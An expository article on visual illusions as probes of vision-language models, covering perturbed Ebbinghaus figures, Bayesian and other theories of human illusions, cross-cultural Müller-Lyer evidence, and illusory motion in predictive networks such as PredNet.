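# Visual illusions and ambiguous figures as tests of what vision-language models see

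## What an illusion is, and how a model answers a question about a picture

A visual illusion is a picture that most people misjudge in the same way. Two equal lines look unequal, or one grey square looks lighter than another of exactly the same grey, and the impression stays after the viewer has measured both. Psychologists have studied such errors since the nineteenth century because a regular error reveals something about how the visual system normally works. In the past few years, researchers have begun showing these pictures to vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take an image and text and answer in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Famous illusions appear all over the internet with their explanations, so a VLM may answer from the picture itself or from what it has learned about similar pictures.

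### The Ebbinghaus circles and their variants

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two orange circles of the same size sit side by side, one surrounded by small grey circles and the other by large grey circles. Human adults almost always see the one among the small circles as larger, according to Science News' *Guppies fall for a classic optical illusion. Doves, usually, do too*. The figure is named after the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, and Illusions Index's *Ebbinghaus Illusion* credits its popularity to a textbook Edward Titchener published in English in 1901.

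One can easily alter the drawing so that one orange circle really is larger, leaving the grey circles where they were. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, showed original and altered versions to 15 VLMs. They asked "Are the two orange circles the same size?" and, separately, the opposite question, and gave credit only when a model got both right. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 1.00 on the originals and 0.00 on the altered pictures. It seems able to detect the size difference, because it scored 0.83 when the researchers deleted the grey circles and left the orange ones unequal. When they deleted only the orange circles, GPT-5 still answered that the two orange circles were the same size.

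The mistake also occurs in ordinary use. In TechRadar's *If ChatGPT can be fooled by this simple optical illusion*, a journalist describes showing ChatGPT an altered Ebbinghaus picture and being told that the circles were "exactly the same size". He argued with it for about 15 minutes, but it didn't change its answer. He attributes the error to ChatGPT searching the web for matching images, but this is a guess, since a model that had learned the figure in training could make the same error without searching.

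The most careful terms for these pictures and their parts come from Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. The grey circles are the *inducers*, which cause the misjudgement. An *actual feature* is how something in the picture measures (the orange circles are equal), and an *apparent feature* is how it looks to people (one is larger). The two differ in a *genuine illusion* but agree in a *fake illusion*, which resembles the famous figure except that the circle that looks larger is larger. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, had already tested pictures of this sort, calling them "illusion-illusions", and Sun and colleagues call their graded alterations "perturbed" images.

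Whether an illusion is genuine depends on the people who see it as well as on the drawing. Shinozaki and colleagues tested their illusions on 52 participants and discarded one, a version of the Ponzo illusion. It should make two equal lines look unequal, but only 28.9% of the participants saw any difference. For every fake illusion and every picture without inducers, the most common answer was the intended one.

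A *reversed illusion* keeps the orange circles equal and swaps the inducers, so the small grey circles surround the other orange circle and the apparent answer changes sides. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew reversed versions because a model biased toward answering "left" will seem to have the illusion on half the pictures and the opposite illusion on the other half. A *control image* is the same picture without the inducers. Its orange circles can be equal or unequal, and only the unequal controls directly test whether a model can detect the size difference at all.

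### From pixels to words

Most current VLMs use a connecting layer to join a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, to a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of one example, Google's Gemma 3 family.

1. The vision encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.
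2. The encoder turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers. While it does so the patches exchange information, which gives each vector both local detail and some of the global structure, as the introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The vector for a piece of an orange circle's edge can therefore also carry something about the grey circles nearby.
3. The connecting layer averages neighbouring vectors until a grid of 16 by 16 remains, 256 in all. It then multiplies each by a matrix that gives it the length the language model works with. The results are "visual tokens".
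4. The language model reads the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) and predicts the answer one token at a time.

*LatentLens* (2026) writes the same procedure down in general form. If the encoder produces vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ for the image, and the question becomes vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the language model receives the single sequence

$$[\mathrm{proj}(v_1),\dots,\mathrm{proj}(v_m),\,e_1,\dots,e_n],$$

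where $\mathrm{proj}$ is the connecting layer. From there on the model treats pieces of the picture much as it treats words. It also learns from words alone: as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes for VLMs in general, training scores the model on the text it predicts and never on the visual tokens. So if the kind of picture is enough to predict the right words, training puts little pressure on the model to use the finer detail.

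How much detail survives depends on the model's design. In Gemma 3, each visual token stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the orange circles are 100 pixels across, a 10% difference in size is ten pixels, less than the width of one patch. A vector can still record where an edge runs inside a patch, but that information has to survive the averaging. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the connecting layer merges four neighbouring vectors into one, and the number of visual tokens grows with the size of the image (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026), so a larger copy of the same drawing reaches the language model in more pieces. Size may not matter much for the mistakes at issue here. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested altered pictures of animals, logos, illusions and other familiar subjects at three sizes, up to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, and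 found that size had only a marginal effect on accuracy.

A vision-language model can get knowledge about famous illusions from several sources. Its language model has usually read a large amount of text before it receives any images, and Vo and colleagues point out that this text alone teaches it visual facts, such as the number of stars on the US flag. The fact that the two circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion are equal is of the same type. The vision encoder may also contribute. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder is first trained in the style of CLIP, an earlier system that learned to match images with their captions. Captions of Ebbinghaus figures tend to name them, so the encoder's vectors could encode "Ebbinghaus figure" as well as the sizes of the circles. The model then undergoes joint training on questions about images, some of which may show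 illusions. The prompt can also identify a picture as an illusion. Ullman put the words "In the following visual illusion" before his questions, and the leading models of 2024 mistook nearly all his fake illusions for real ones.

Models do have this knowledge. Vo and colleagues showed five VLMs the unaltered versions of six classic illusions, and all five could give the name, the question people usually ask about the figure, and the standard answer.

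### When an answer depends on the picture

*Visual grounding* means that an answer depends on what is in the image. It can be tested by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes. A correct answer about a single image isn't enough to show grounding, because "the circles are equal" is correct for the genuine Ebbinghaus figure whether the model compared the circles or recalled the textbook answer.

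Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) use matched pairs of images in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with a third leg added, and the model is asked the same question about both. They use the term "visual ignorance" for cases where an edit should change the model's answer but doesn't. Sun and colleagues add that the answer should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant fact, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would be sensitive to the image but no more reliable.

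By this standard, GPT-5's answers about the Ebbinghaus circles are poorly grounded. The most striking evidence is its score on pictures with no orange circles. But the final answer had to be yes or no, so the model had no proper way to report that the circles were missing.

Which part of the image is relevant depends on the question. If someone asks which circle *is* larger, only the orange circles matter, and an answer influenced by the grey ones relies on the wrong part of the picture. If the question is which circle *looks* larger to people, the grey circles are relevant too.

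### Three explanations and what they predict

A model may say that one of two equal circles is larger, or that two unequal circles are equal. One possibility is that the inducers shift the model's judgement, much as they shift a person's. In people, one influential account attributes the shift to expectations that the visual system brings to the picture. Another possibility is *recall*, where the model recognises the figure and answers from stored knowledge of it. A third is that the model cannot resolve the difference because the encoder and the connecting layer do not preserve the detail in usable form.

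The table shows the answer each explanation predicts to the question "Which orange circle is larger?" when the options are left, right and same.

| Picture | Correct answer | Inducers shift the judgement | Recall of the figure | Difference not resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: equal circles, small inducers on the left | same | left | same | same, or a guess |
| Fake: left circle larger, small inducers on the left | left | left | same | same, or a guess |
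| Reversed: equal circles, small inducers on the right | same | right | same | same, or a guess |
| Control with equal circles | same | same | same | same, or a guess |
| Control with left circle larger | left | left | left, if the model no longer recognises the figure | same, or a guess |

No single row is enough to show how a model reached its answer. With the genuine illusion, a model can answer "same" either by recalling the famous figure or by measuring the circles accurately. The fake illusion separates these two, but a correct answer there may come from the inducers, which happen to suggest the right answer, and a wrong "same" may come from recall or from poor resolution. The control with unequal circles separates recall from poor resolution, but a picture without its inducers may still resemble the famous figure enough to trigger recall. Ullman ran into this problem when several leading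 models described his plain control images as illusions.

Sun and colleagues' Ebbinghaus scores include a fair match for each column. GPT-5 scored 1.00 on genuine pictures, 0.00 on altered ones and 0.83 on unequal controls, which fits recall. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 0.00 on the genuine pictures and 0.96 on the altered ones, which is roughly what the inducers would produce. But it scored only 0.64 on controls with equal circles, so some of its errors probably come from a tendency to answer "different" regardless of the grey circles. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 0.03 on unequal controls and 1.00 on equal ones, which could equally mean that it cannot resolve the difference or that it has a habit of answering "same". Shinozaki and colleagues suspected such a habit in the models they tested.

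Yes-or-no questions also don't show which circle the model takes to be larger. Watanabe's test does, because its question named both sides. It was run in October 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning. On Ebbinghaus controls with a real 10% difference, the models picked the larger circle almost every time, which rules out poor resolution as an explanation for this figure and these models. When asked which circle *looks* larger in the genuine and reversed pictures, Sonnet chose the circle surrounded by small inducers, whichever side it was on.

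That last result is good evidence that the answers depend on the inducers, but weaker evidence against recall than it first seems. The table applies to questions about fact. When the question is about appearance, a model that has learned the rule "the circle among small circles looks larger" can apply it to a reversed picture as easily as to the original, without distortion in how it compares the sizes. Watanabe concedes that the data cannot distinguish a human-like bias in the model's processing from learned descriptions of how such figures look to people.

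The same limit applies even more strongly to claims about experience. Shinozaki and colleagues instructed their models to answer by how the figure "appears subjectively to you", and the models chose one of the options. Such answers are evidence about processing, and across enough variants of a picture they can show whether the inducers, the circles themselves or recognition of the figure determined the output. They do not show that one circle looked larger to the model in the way it does to a person, because a system with no experience could produce the same text. Ullman acknowledges the objection that models merely produce text in response to an input, and he declines to argue about what, if anything, lies behind the text.

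## Why human vision produces illusions: the account from prior expectations

A short line close to the eye and a long line far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone doesn't determine the length of the line. On one long-standing view, the visual system fills in the missing information with expectations about what the world is usually like. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the nineteenth century that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. In a passage from 1881 that Goriely (2025) quotes, he calls illusions, where perception conflicts with reality, "particularly instructive" for finding out how normal perception works. The British psychologist Richard Gregory took up the idea of perception as inference in the 1960s, and researchers now usually state it in terms of probability.

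Much of the argument has been about the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with the fins reversed, so they spread outward like an arrow's tail feathers. Most people see the line with the tails as longer. Bach's *Müller-Lyer Illusion* includes an interactive version in which the viewer drags an arrowhead to the apparent midpoint of a line. Bach reports missing the midpoint by about 10% himself.

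### Combining a measurement with an expectation

Suppose the visual system has a noisy measurement $m$ of a length $x$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible length after the measurement:

$$p(x\mid m)\;\propto\;p(m\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The likelihood, $p(m\mid x)$, is how probable the measurement $m$ would be if the length were $x$. The prior, $p(x)$, is how probable that length was before the measurement. The posterior is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

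The simplest case has a bell curve (a Gaussian) for both. Let the measurement have noise $s_m$, and let the prior have mean $\mu$ and spread $s_p$. The posterior is then also a bell curve, and it peaks where the pull of the measurement balances the pull of the prior, at $(m-x)/s_m^2=(x-\mu)/s_p^2$. Solving for $x$ gives the estimate

$$\hat{x}=\frac{s_p^2\,m+s_m^2\,\mu}{s_p^2+s_m^2}.$$

In this account, what a person sees is a weighted average of the eye's measurement and the visual system's prior expectation. The noisier the measurement, the more weight the expectation gets.

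Now take two lines that both measure 12, with noise 1. Suppose the arrowheads lead the visual system to expect a length of 10 and the tails lead it to expect 14, each with a spread of 2. The first estimate is $(4\times12+1\times10)/5=11.6$ and the second is $(4\times12+1\times14)/5=12.4$. Equal lines come out unequal. The numbers are invented, but they show how the size of the illusion depends on the quality of the evidence:

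| Noise in the measurement | Weight on the measurement | Estimate with arrowheads | Estimate with tails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |

The same arithmetic explains a common way of measuring illusions in people. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, participants adjusted one line of a Müller-Lyer figure until it looked as long as the other. With noise 1, the line with arrowheads has to measure 13 for its estimate to reach 12.4, which is also the estimate for a line of 12 with tails, so the strength of the illusion is 1 unit.

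Nothing in the formula says why arrowheads should go with 10 and tails with 14. Gregory had a proposal, which Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, quote from his 1963 paper. The figure with tails resembles the inside corner of a room, where the walls meet at an edge some way off. The figure with arrowheads resembles the outside corner of a house or a box, whose edge is the nearest part. If two edges cast images of equal length, the farther one must really be longer, so the visual system enlarges it. (The worked example skips the step through distance and puts its outcome straight into the prior means.)

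Without an independent reason for the prior, the account can fit almost anything. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, an orange circle surrounded by small grey circles looks larger than it is. If the visual system expected neighbouring things to be of similar size, the orange circle would have a low prior mean and should look smaller. A defender could reply that the small grey circles suggest distance, and that a distant orange circle must be bigger than its image implies. That may be true, but choosing the prior after seeing the illusion doesn't explain much.

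### Evidence that vision relies on expectations

The best cases are those where evidence outside the illusion supports the expectation. One is the checker-shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson created in 1995. A green object casts a shadow across a chequerboard. Square B, inside the shadow, looks much lighter than square A, outside it, although the two are the same grey on the page.

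The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. A surface that reflects 30% of 100 units in full light sends the eye 30 units, and so does a surface that reflects 60% of 50 units in shadow. So if a square in shadow on a real chequerboard sends the eye as much light as a square outside the shadow, it is made of lighter material. Seeing the shaded square as lighter would be correct for a real board, and is a mistake here only because both squares are printed in the same ink. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, attributes the effect to this kind of reasoning about shadows and surfaces. Another possible explanation is contrast. *The 10 best optical illusions that will blow your mind* (Cutmore, 2025) classes the picture as a contrast illusion, and the darker squares around B would make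 it look lighter even without a shadow.

A flat disc that fades from light at the top to dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same image, so the image alone doesn't determine the shape. People see the shape that fits light from above, where light normally comes from.

The most relevant evidence on the Müller-Lyer figure comes from the statistics of natural scenes. Amir and Firestone cite modelling work in which these statistics were enough to produce the illusion, without buildings or other human artefacts. The prior in this work comes from measurements of the world, which answers the complaint that researchers choose a prior to suit the result. The work shows that such a prior could produce the illusion, but not that the brain computes it this way.

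### Explanations that don't need a prior

Several other theories explain the Müller-Lyer illusion by how the visual system processes the signal, with no assumption about what the lines represent. Müller-Lyer himself thought that people include a line's surroundings when they judge its length. In later versions of his idea, the visual system averages over the whole figure. The figure with tails is longer from tip to tip, so its central line looks longer too. Another theory is based on spatial filtering. If early vision discards fine detail, as a blurred photograph does, the tails smear outward past the ends of the line and the arrowheads smear inward. Other theories are based on eye movements that overshoot or on lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Amir and Firestone, who review all of these theories, report that researchers have not agreed on an explanation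 and increasingly suspect that several mechanisms produce the same effect.

Different illusions may also arise at different stages of visual processing. Yang and colleagues trace Mach bands, the false light and dark stripes people see along the border between two greys, to the retina. They trace the Zöllner illusion, where short slanted strokes make parallel lines seem to tilt, to neurons that respond to orientation. On their account, only later stages combine cues to depth and size, as in the Ponzo illusion, where converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer.

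Efficient coding is a more general alternative to the account from prior expectations. Neurons can carry only so much information, and most points in an image closely resemble their neighbours. A system that mainly transmits differences saves capacity, but it exaggerates contrast. Yang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts lead to illusions in both brains and artificial networks. The exaggeration can be useful. In their example, Mach bands help radiologists detect faint boundaries between tissues. Exaggerating differences also predicts the correct direction of the Ebbinghaus illusion, which is hard to explain with the simplest prior. Both accounts depend on what scenes are usually like, but efficient coding uses this to select what to transmit, while a Bayesian prior helps to infer what is in the scene.

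These theories are hard to separate by experiment. The Bayesian account predicts a larger illusion when the evidence gets worse, but a filtering account predicts the same when the cause is blur. The theories may not always compete, because a neural filter could be how the brain implements a prior.

A recent result counts against the simplest form of the Bayesian account. If the visual system settles on a single best estimate of a distance, its other judgements should use that estimate, so an object that crosses a longer-looking gap in the same time should look faster. Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues tested this in *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are non-functional* (2026) and found that the illusion did not affect perceived speed. The visual system may therefore hold more than one estimate of the same distance.

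### Does the Müller-Lyer illusion come from living among corners?

If Gregory was right about corners, the illusion should be weaker in people who grow up without rectangular buildings. The most influential evidence for this came from the psychologist Marshall Segall and his collaborators, who tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures over six years. Participants saw 12 versions of the figure, in which the lines differed in length by varying amounts, and said which line was longer. Segall's team counted the answers that fit the illusion and compared the totals with ethnographers' notes on local buildings and landscape. The illusion was strong in American students, weak in many other groups, and almost absent in the San of southern Africa. The team concluded that a "carpentered" environment strengthens or even produces the illusion.

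Gregory cited these results, along with the case of a patient who lost his sight in infancy, regained it through surgery about fifty years later and was largely free of the illusions. In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues used the Müller-Lyer data as their leading example in arguing that psychology relies too heavily on "WEIRD" people, from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies.

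Amir and Firestone argue that the strong version of this account, in which the illusion comes from visual experience peculiar to some cultures and would not exist without it, is almost certainly false. The most direct evidence against it comes from animals. In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food and then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish chose the line with the tails, and control conditions ruled out a simple preference for the figure that took up more space. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons behave similarly. *In Perception …*, a discussion on a philosophy website, includes results from a grey parrot that could name the colour of the bigger or smaller of two lines, or say "none". He reported the usual illusion in 32 of 50 tests and the reverse in only two.

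Laboratory animals also live among corners, and the horses in one study grew up in a barn, so exposure to corners might explain why animals respond to the illusion too. Amir and Firestone consider this unlikely for flies, whose gaze also follows the illusion. They add that curved fins work as well as straight ones, that figures with no lines at all can produce the effect, and that people get it from touch as well as sight.

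Children who gain their sight late are a harder test of the idea that people learn the illusion by looking. Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind* describes a study of children aged 8 to 16, born with cataracts so dense that they could see little more than hand movements close to their faces. Forty-eight hours after surgery, they were as susceptible to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions as sighted children of the same age and background. They had touched walls and boxes for years, but touch doesn't teach how a corner projects onto a flat image, the knowledge Gregory's theory requires. Their results are also stronger evidence than those of a single patient whom Gregory saw after half a century of blindness.

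The cross-cultural data are less consistent than the textbooks suggest. By 1901, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had tested the illusion in the Torres Strait, using a sliding device that people adjusted until the two lines looked equal. All of the Murray Islanders he tested saw the illusion, though less strongly than English adults. But in his later work in India, two forest-dwelling groups, the Urális and Sholagas, saw it more strongly than the English did. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, Amir and Firestone also found that the classic studies discarded inconvenient data and omitted appropriate statistical tests. The "new research" reported late in 2026 in *Scientists Are Disputing This 'WEIRD' Optical Illusion Theory From The '60s* (Nash, 2026) is their 2025 review.

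Experience may still affect illusions, and the best evidence that it does comes from the Himba, a people of rural Namibia. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment on the Development of the Ebbinghaus Illusion* covers 336 people in Britain and Namibia. British children saw a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while Himba children in traditional villages saw none until 9 or 10, and the gap persisted into adulthood. Namibian children in the nearest town saw a stronger illusion than those in the villages, which matters because both groups come from the same region.

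The cause may be attention, however, rather than a different expectation about size. De Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues also found a weaker Ebbinghaus illusion among the Himba. They had predicted this because they expected Himba viewers to concentrate on the central circle and notice the surrounding ones less. A comparison of people in the United States and China, also described in Scientific American, found no strong difference in the same illusion.

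*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports an even larger contrast for the Coffer illusion, a pattern that people can see as rectangles or as circles. Of the British and American participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba villagers saw only circles or saw circles first. This measures which of two readings a person notices first, so it belongs with ambiguous figures more than with misjudged lengths, and no one has yet shown that buildings cause the difference.

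The claim that the Müller-Lyer illusion requires a carpentered world now looks very weak, although the claim that upbringing changes the strength of some illusions is much better supported. For the Bayesian account, this mainly affects where the prior comes from. Guppies and newly sighted children could see the illusion because they inherited an expectation that evolution built up from natural scenes. But they could equally see it because their visual systems blur or average, so the evidence against Gregory's explanation based on corners doesn't decide between priors and rival explanations.

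### Knowing the truth doesn't remove the illusion

In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that a person who has just measured the two Müller-Lyer lines and found them equal "still finds one looking longer than the other". He concluded that vision is "informationally encapsulated", meaning that it uses a limited store of information and has no access to what the person believes. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the same example to argue that early vision is *cognitively impenetrable*. On this view, beliefs and wishes do not alter how early vision processes an image. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl defended a similar position in 2016, arguing that experiments which seem to show beliefs changing perception often measure something else, such as a change in judgement, memory or attention, or participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants.

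The persistence of the illusion is puzzling if perception is inference, because an ideal reasoner uses everything it knows. If a viewer's knowledge that both lines measure 12 entered the formula as a prior with mean 12 and a tiny spread, both estimates would be 12 and the illusion would disappear. It doesn't, so the inference must take place in a system that has its own expectations and doesn't use better information held elsewhere. Watanabe tried a comparable test on models, with eight wordings of each question that ended by telling the model the truth and asking how the picture looked anyway.

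### A prior in perception and a belief about a picture

Expectations can therefore influence an answer in two ways. A perceptual prior shifts the estimate based on features of the picture, such as the fins, by an amount that depends on the evidence. A recalled belief about a famous picture can supply the answer without any estimate.

Seeing the illusion and reciting the known answer lead to different responses when someone alters the figure. Suppose the line with arrowheads really is longer, at 14 against 12. With noise of 1, the viewer estimates its length as 13.2 and that of the line with tails as 12.4, as before. The viewer picks the right line but sees a difference of 0.8 instead of 2. Someone who recognises the Müller-Lyer figure and recites that the lines are equal will say so whether the line with arrowheads is 14 or 20.

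Mathematically, however, the distinction between a prior and a fixed belief is a matter of degree. If the prior for the difference between the two lines has a mean of zero and a spread of 0.1, the formula turns a measured difference of 2 with noise 1 into an estimate of about 0.02, and anyone would report the lines as equal. A sufficiently confident prior therefore looks from the outside just like a fixed belief. To tell them apart, researchers need to know where the expectation enters the process and what can change it.

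Robert McCauley and Henrich argued in 2006 that years of culturally shaped experience could change how the Müller-Lyer illusion looks, though they accepted that a belief may have no immediate effect on it. Amir and Firestone reply that theories of encapsulation usually allow for such slow change. If so, the illusion's persistence shows only that vision resists immediate correction, not that learning can't affect it. The parrot stopped reporting the illusion after many exposures, and repeated exposure also weakens it in people.

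Attention is perhaps the most difficult case for Pylyshyn's claim that vision is "impenetrable" to belief. A viewer who knows about the Ebbinghaus illusion can choose to concentrate on the two central circles. If that weakens the illusion, the viewer's belief has changed what vision takes in, but not how vision processes it. Pylyshyn's position allows this, though his critics can fairly ask how many effects of belief it then rules out.

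People's answers don't settle the matter either, because they depend on perception, attention and belief. Rivers already suspected that some of his groups differed more in how they approached the task than in what they saw. Human participants can at least separate what they believe from what they see, by telling an experimenter that the lines are equal but one looks longer.

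## Experiments on vision networks trained without text

A neural network trained only on images or video can't report what it believes or how a picture looks. But its training included no text about illusions, so it can't be repeating a textbook answer about the Ebbinghaus circles. If it responds to an illusion roughly as people do, the response must come from its training images, its training task, or its architecture.

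If training on images alone can produce a bias, a VLM's vision encoder could have the same bias and pass a wrong measurement to the language model. The networks in these experiments are only loosely comparable to VLM encoders, many of which learn from captions as well as images. Unlike people or chatbots, these networks don't answer in words, so researchers have to choose which of a network's numbers to count as its response.

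### Brightness, colour and a grid of discs

The early results came from networks built for ordinary engineering tasks. Yang and colleagues describe image classifiers, trained only to recognise objects in photographs, whose outputs suggest human-like biases for brightness and size contrast. They distinguish these classifiers from networks trained on people's answers to illusions. Training on those answers shows that the bias can be learned, which is much less interesting than a bias that appears without such training.

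In 2019, Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported that networks trained to restore damaged images shift brightness and colour as people do. These networks output an image, so researchers can test them by putting in two identical grey patches on different backgrounds and comparing the patches that come out. Training to remove blur could produce such a shift. Blur reduces the contrast between neighbouring regions, so a network that learns to undo blur learns to increase that contrast, and it may make a grey patch on a dark background too light. This explanation needs no assumption about shadows or lighting.

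Eric Sun and Ron Dekel had to use a less direct measure in 2021, because a classifier outputs object categories rather than pictures. They studied the scintillating grid, where white discs sit at the crossings of grey lines and people see dark spots flicker inside them. They darkened the discs step by step and measured how far the classifier's internal response moved from its response to the original. The distance grew and then shrank, so the response to white discs was closer to the response to black discs than to the response to grey ones. Control images rarely produced this pattern. But a network's internal responses to two pictures can be close for reasons unrelated to flickering spots. For example, white and black discs both stand out from the grey lines, unlike grey ones.

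Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has compared networks with people more directly. In *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) study a network that estimates the colour of surfaces under changing light. They compare it with people on the same task, rather than scoring it only against the physical truth, and ask which cues the network and people each use, such as the immediate surround or the average colour of the scene.

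### Rotation in a still picture

The rotating snakes, a pattern by the Japanese psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, consist of rings of black, blue, white and yellow segments. Most people see the rings turn, especially when they move their eyes. The order of the segments causes the illusion. The rings look still when the same segments are arranged symmetrically.

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Eiji Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) showed the pattern to PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, a theory in which each stage of the visual system predicts its own input and passes on only the errors. The network trained on about 530,000 frames of video from cameras on the caps of people spending a day at Disney World.

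For the test, the network received 20 identical copies of the still picture and predicted the next frame. It then used that prediction as input to predict another. A separate program measured the optical flow between predicted frames, an estimate of how far and in what direction each part of the picture has moved. Given videos of a real propeller, PredNet predicted the correct direction of rotation after about 40,000 training frames. It predicted rotation in the snakes only after about 400,000 frames, in the direction people see. The control image produced small movements that didn't add up to rotation.

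Members of the same group extended the result. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, tested 1,500 pictures and found that the networks clearly separated motion illusions from other images, but occasionally produced motion for ordinary paintings and photographs. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, used a predictive network to generate new patterns, and people saw motion in them too. This is better evidence than a match on one famous picture, because the network generated illusions the researchers didn't already have. Still, if the new patterns share the uneven steps in brightness that make the snakes appear to move, any system sensitive to those steps could have found them.

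These results depended on PredNet behaving reliably. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, first reproduced the original finding with a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. They then trained ten more networks with the same architecture and videos, but on twice as many frames. The ten differed only in their random initialization. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted only weak motion or no rotation. None of the ten predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the illusion, although that version works well on people, and neither did ten further networks trained on greyscale video.

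People also differ in what they see. In a 1979 study of a related pattern, which Kirubeswaran and Storrs cite, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it go the other way, or saw it change direction. So disagreement among the ten networks isn't enough to rule out PredNet as a model of human vision. The greyscale failure is stronger evidence against it. Networks that predicted video better also tended to show slightly less illusory motion, which is some evidence against the idea that the illusion is a side effect of good prediction.

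Perhaps PredNet was simply the wrong network. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tried ten others that estimate motion directly, including several modelled on the brain. They also imitated eye movements by shifting the picture 15 to 120 pixels between frames. To score a model, they compared the motion it reported at each of $n$ points, $P_i$, with the motion of a disc that really turns in the direction people see, $R_i$:

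$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i\cdot R_i}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and −1 means rotation the opposite way. Nearly all the models detected the correct motion when the disc really rotated. On the illusion, most scored close to zero. Only one, a brain-inspired model named Dual, partly matched what people see, mainly when the simulated eye movements were small. The rotation in its output was patchy, and the direction often reversed for a red and green version that most people see turning the usual way.

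| Picture | Most people | Original PredNet | Ten retrained PredNets | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes with blue and yellow | rotation | same direction | 4 same, 1 opposite, 5 weak or none | partly the same direction |
| Snakes in greyscale | rotation | none | none in all ten | partly the same direction |
| Snakes with red and green | rotation | not tested | not tested | often opposite |
| Control image with blue and yellow | none | none | none in all ten | little or none |

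### Whether the same error means the same mechanism

PredNet and Dual both produce rotation for the blue and yellow snakes, but their results differ when the colours change. At most one of them can be computing the illusion as the brain does, and quite possibly neither is. Kirubeswaran and Storrs cite a 2020 model by Michael Bach and Lea Atala-Gérard that reproduces the illusion without any learning. It needs only standard motion detectors whose output levels off when the input is strong. The illusion is therefore easier to reproduce than one might think, and reproducing it doesn't narrow down the possible mechanisms very much.

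Looking inside the network gives a stricter test. In macaque monkeys, motion-sensitive cells respond to the different segments of the Rotating Snakes figure with different delays, and one theory attributes the illusion to those delays. Kirubeswaran and Storrs showed PredNet single flashed bars and found no such delay in its first layer. They then showed it bars that shade from one colour to another. People see such bars move in a direction that depends on brightness, but the original PredNet predicted motion toward whichever end contrasted more with the background.

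One result favoured PredNet. When the researchers cut the snakes down to pairs of neighbouring bars, the original network predicted motion in the human direction for three of the four coloured pairs and never significantly in the opposite direction. But the retrained copies disagreed with each other. For the black and blue pair, three predicted motion to the right and three to the left.

Part of PredNet's response may come from how the motion is measured. Its generated frames are imperfect copies, and low-contrast areas may fade faster than high-contrast ones. A motion-detection program would register this uneven fading as drift. Kirubeswaran and Storrs raise this possibility, but note that it fits the results for the shaded bars better than those for the snakes and doesn't explain the greyscale failure.

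The classic hue cancellation experiment can mislead researchers about colour vision. In it, a person adds coloured light to a test light until it looks neutral. The amounts needed across the spectrum form curves that psychologists have read as evidence for opponent colour channels in the brain, red against green and blue against yellow. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, gave the task to networks that did nothing to the signal after a simulated retina had turned the light into three numbers. The networks had no opponent channels but still produced human-like curves, because of the task and the choice of cancelling lights.

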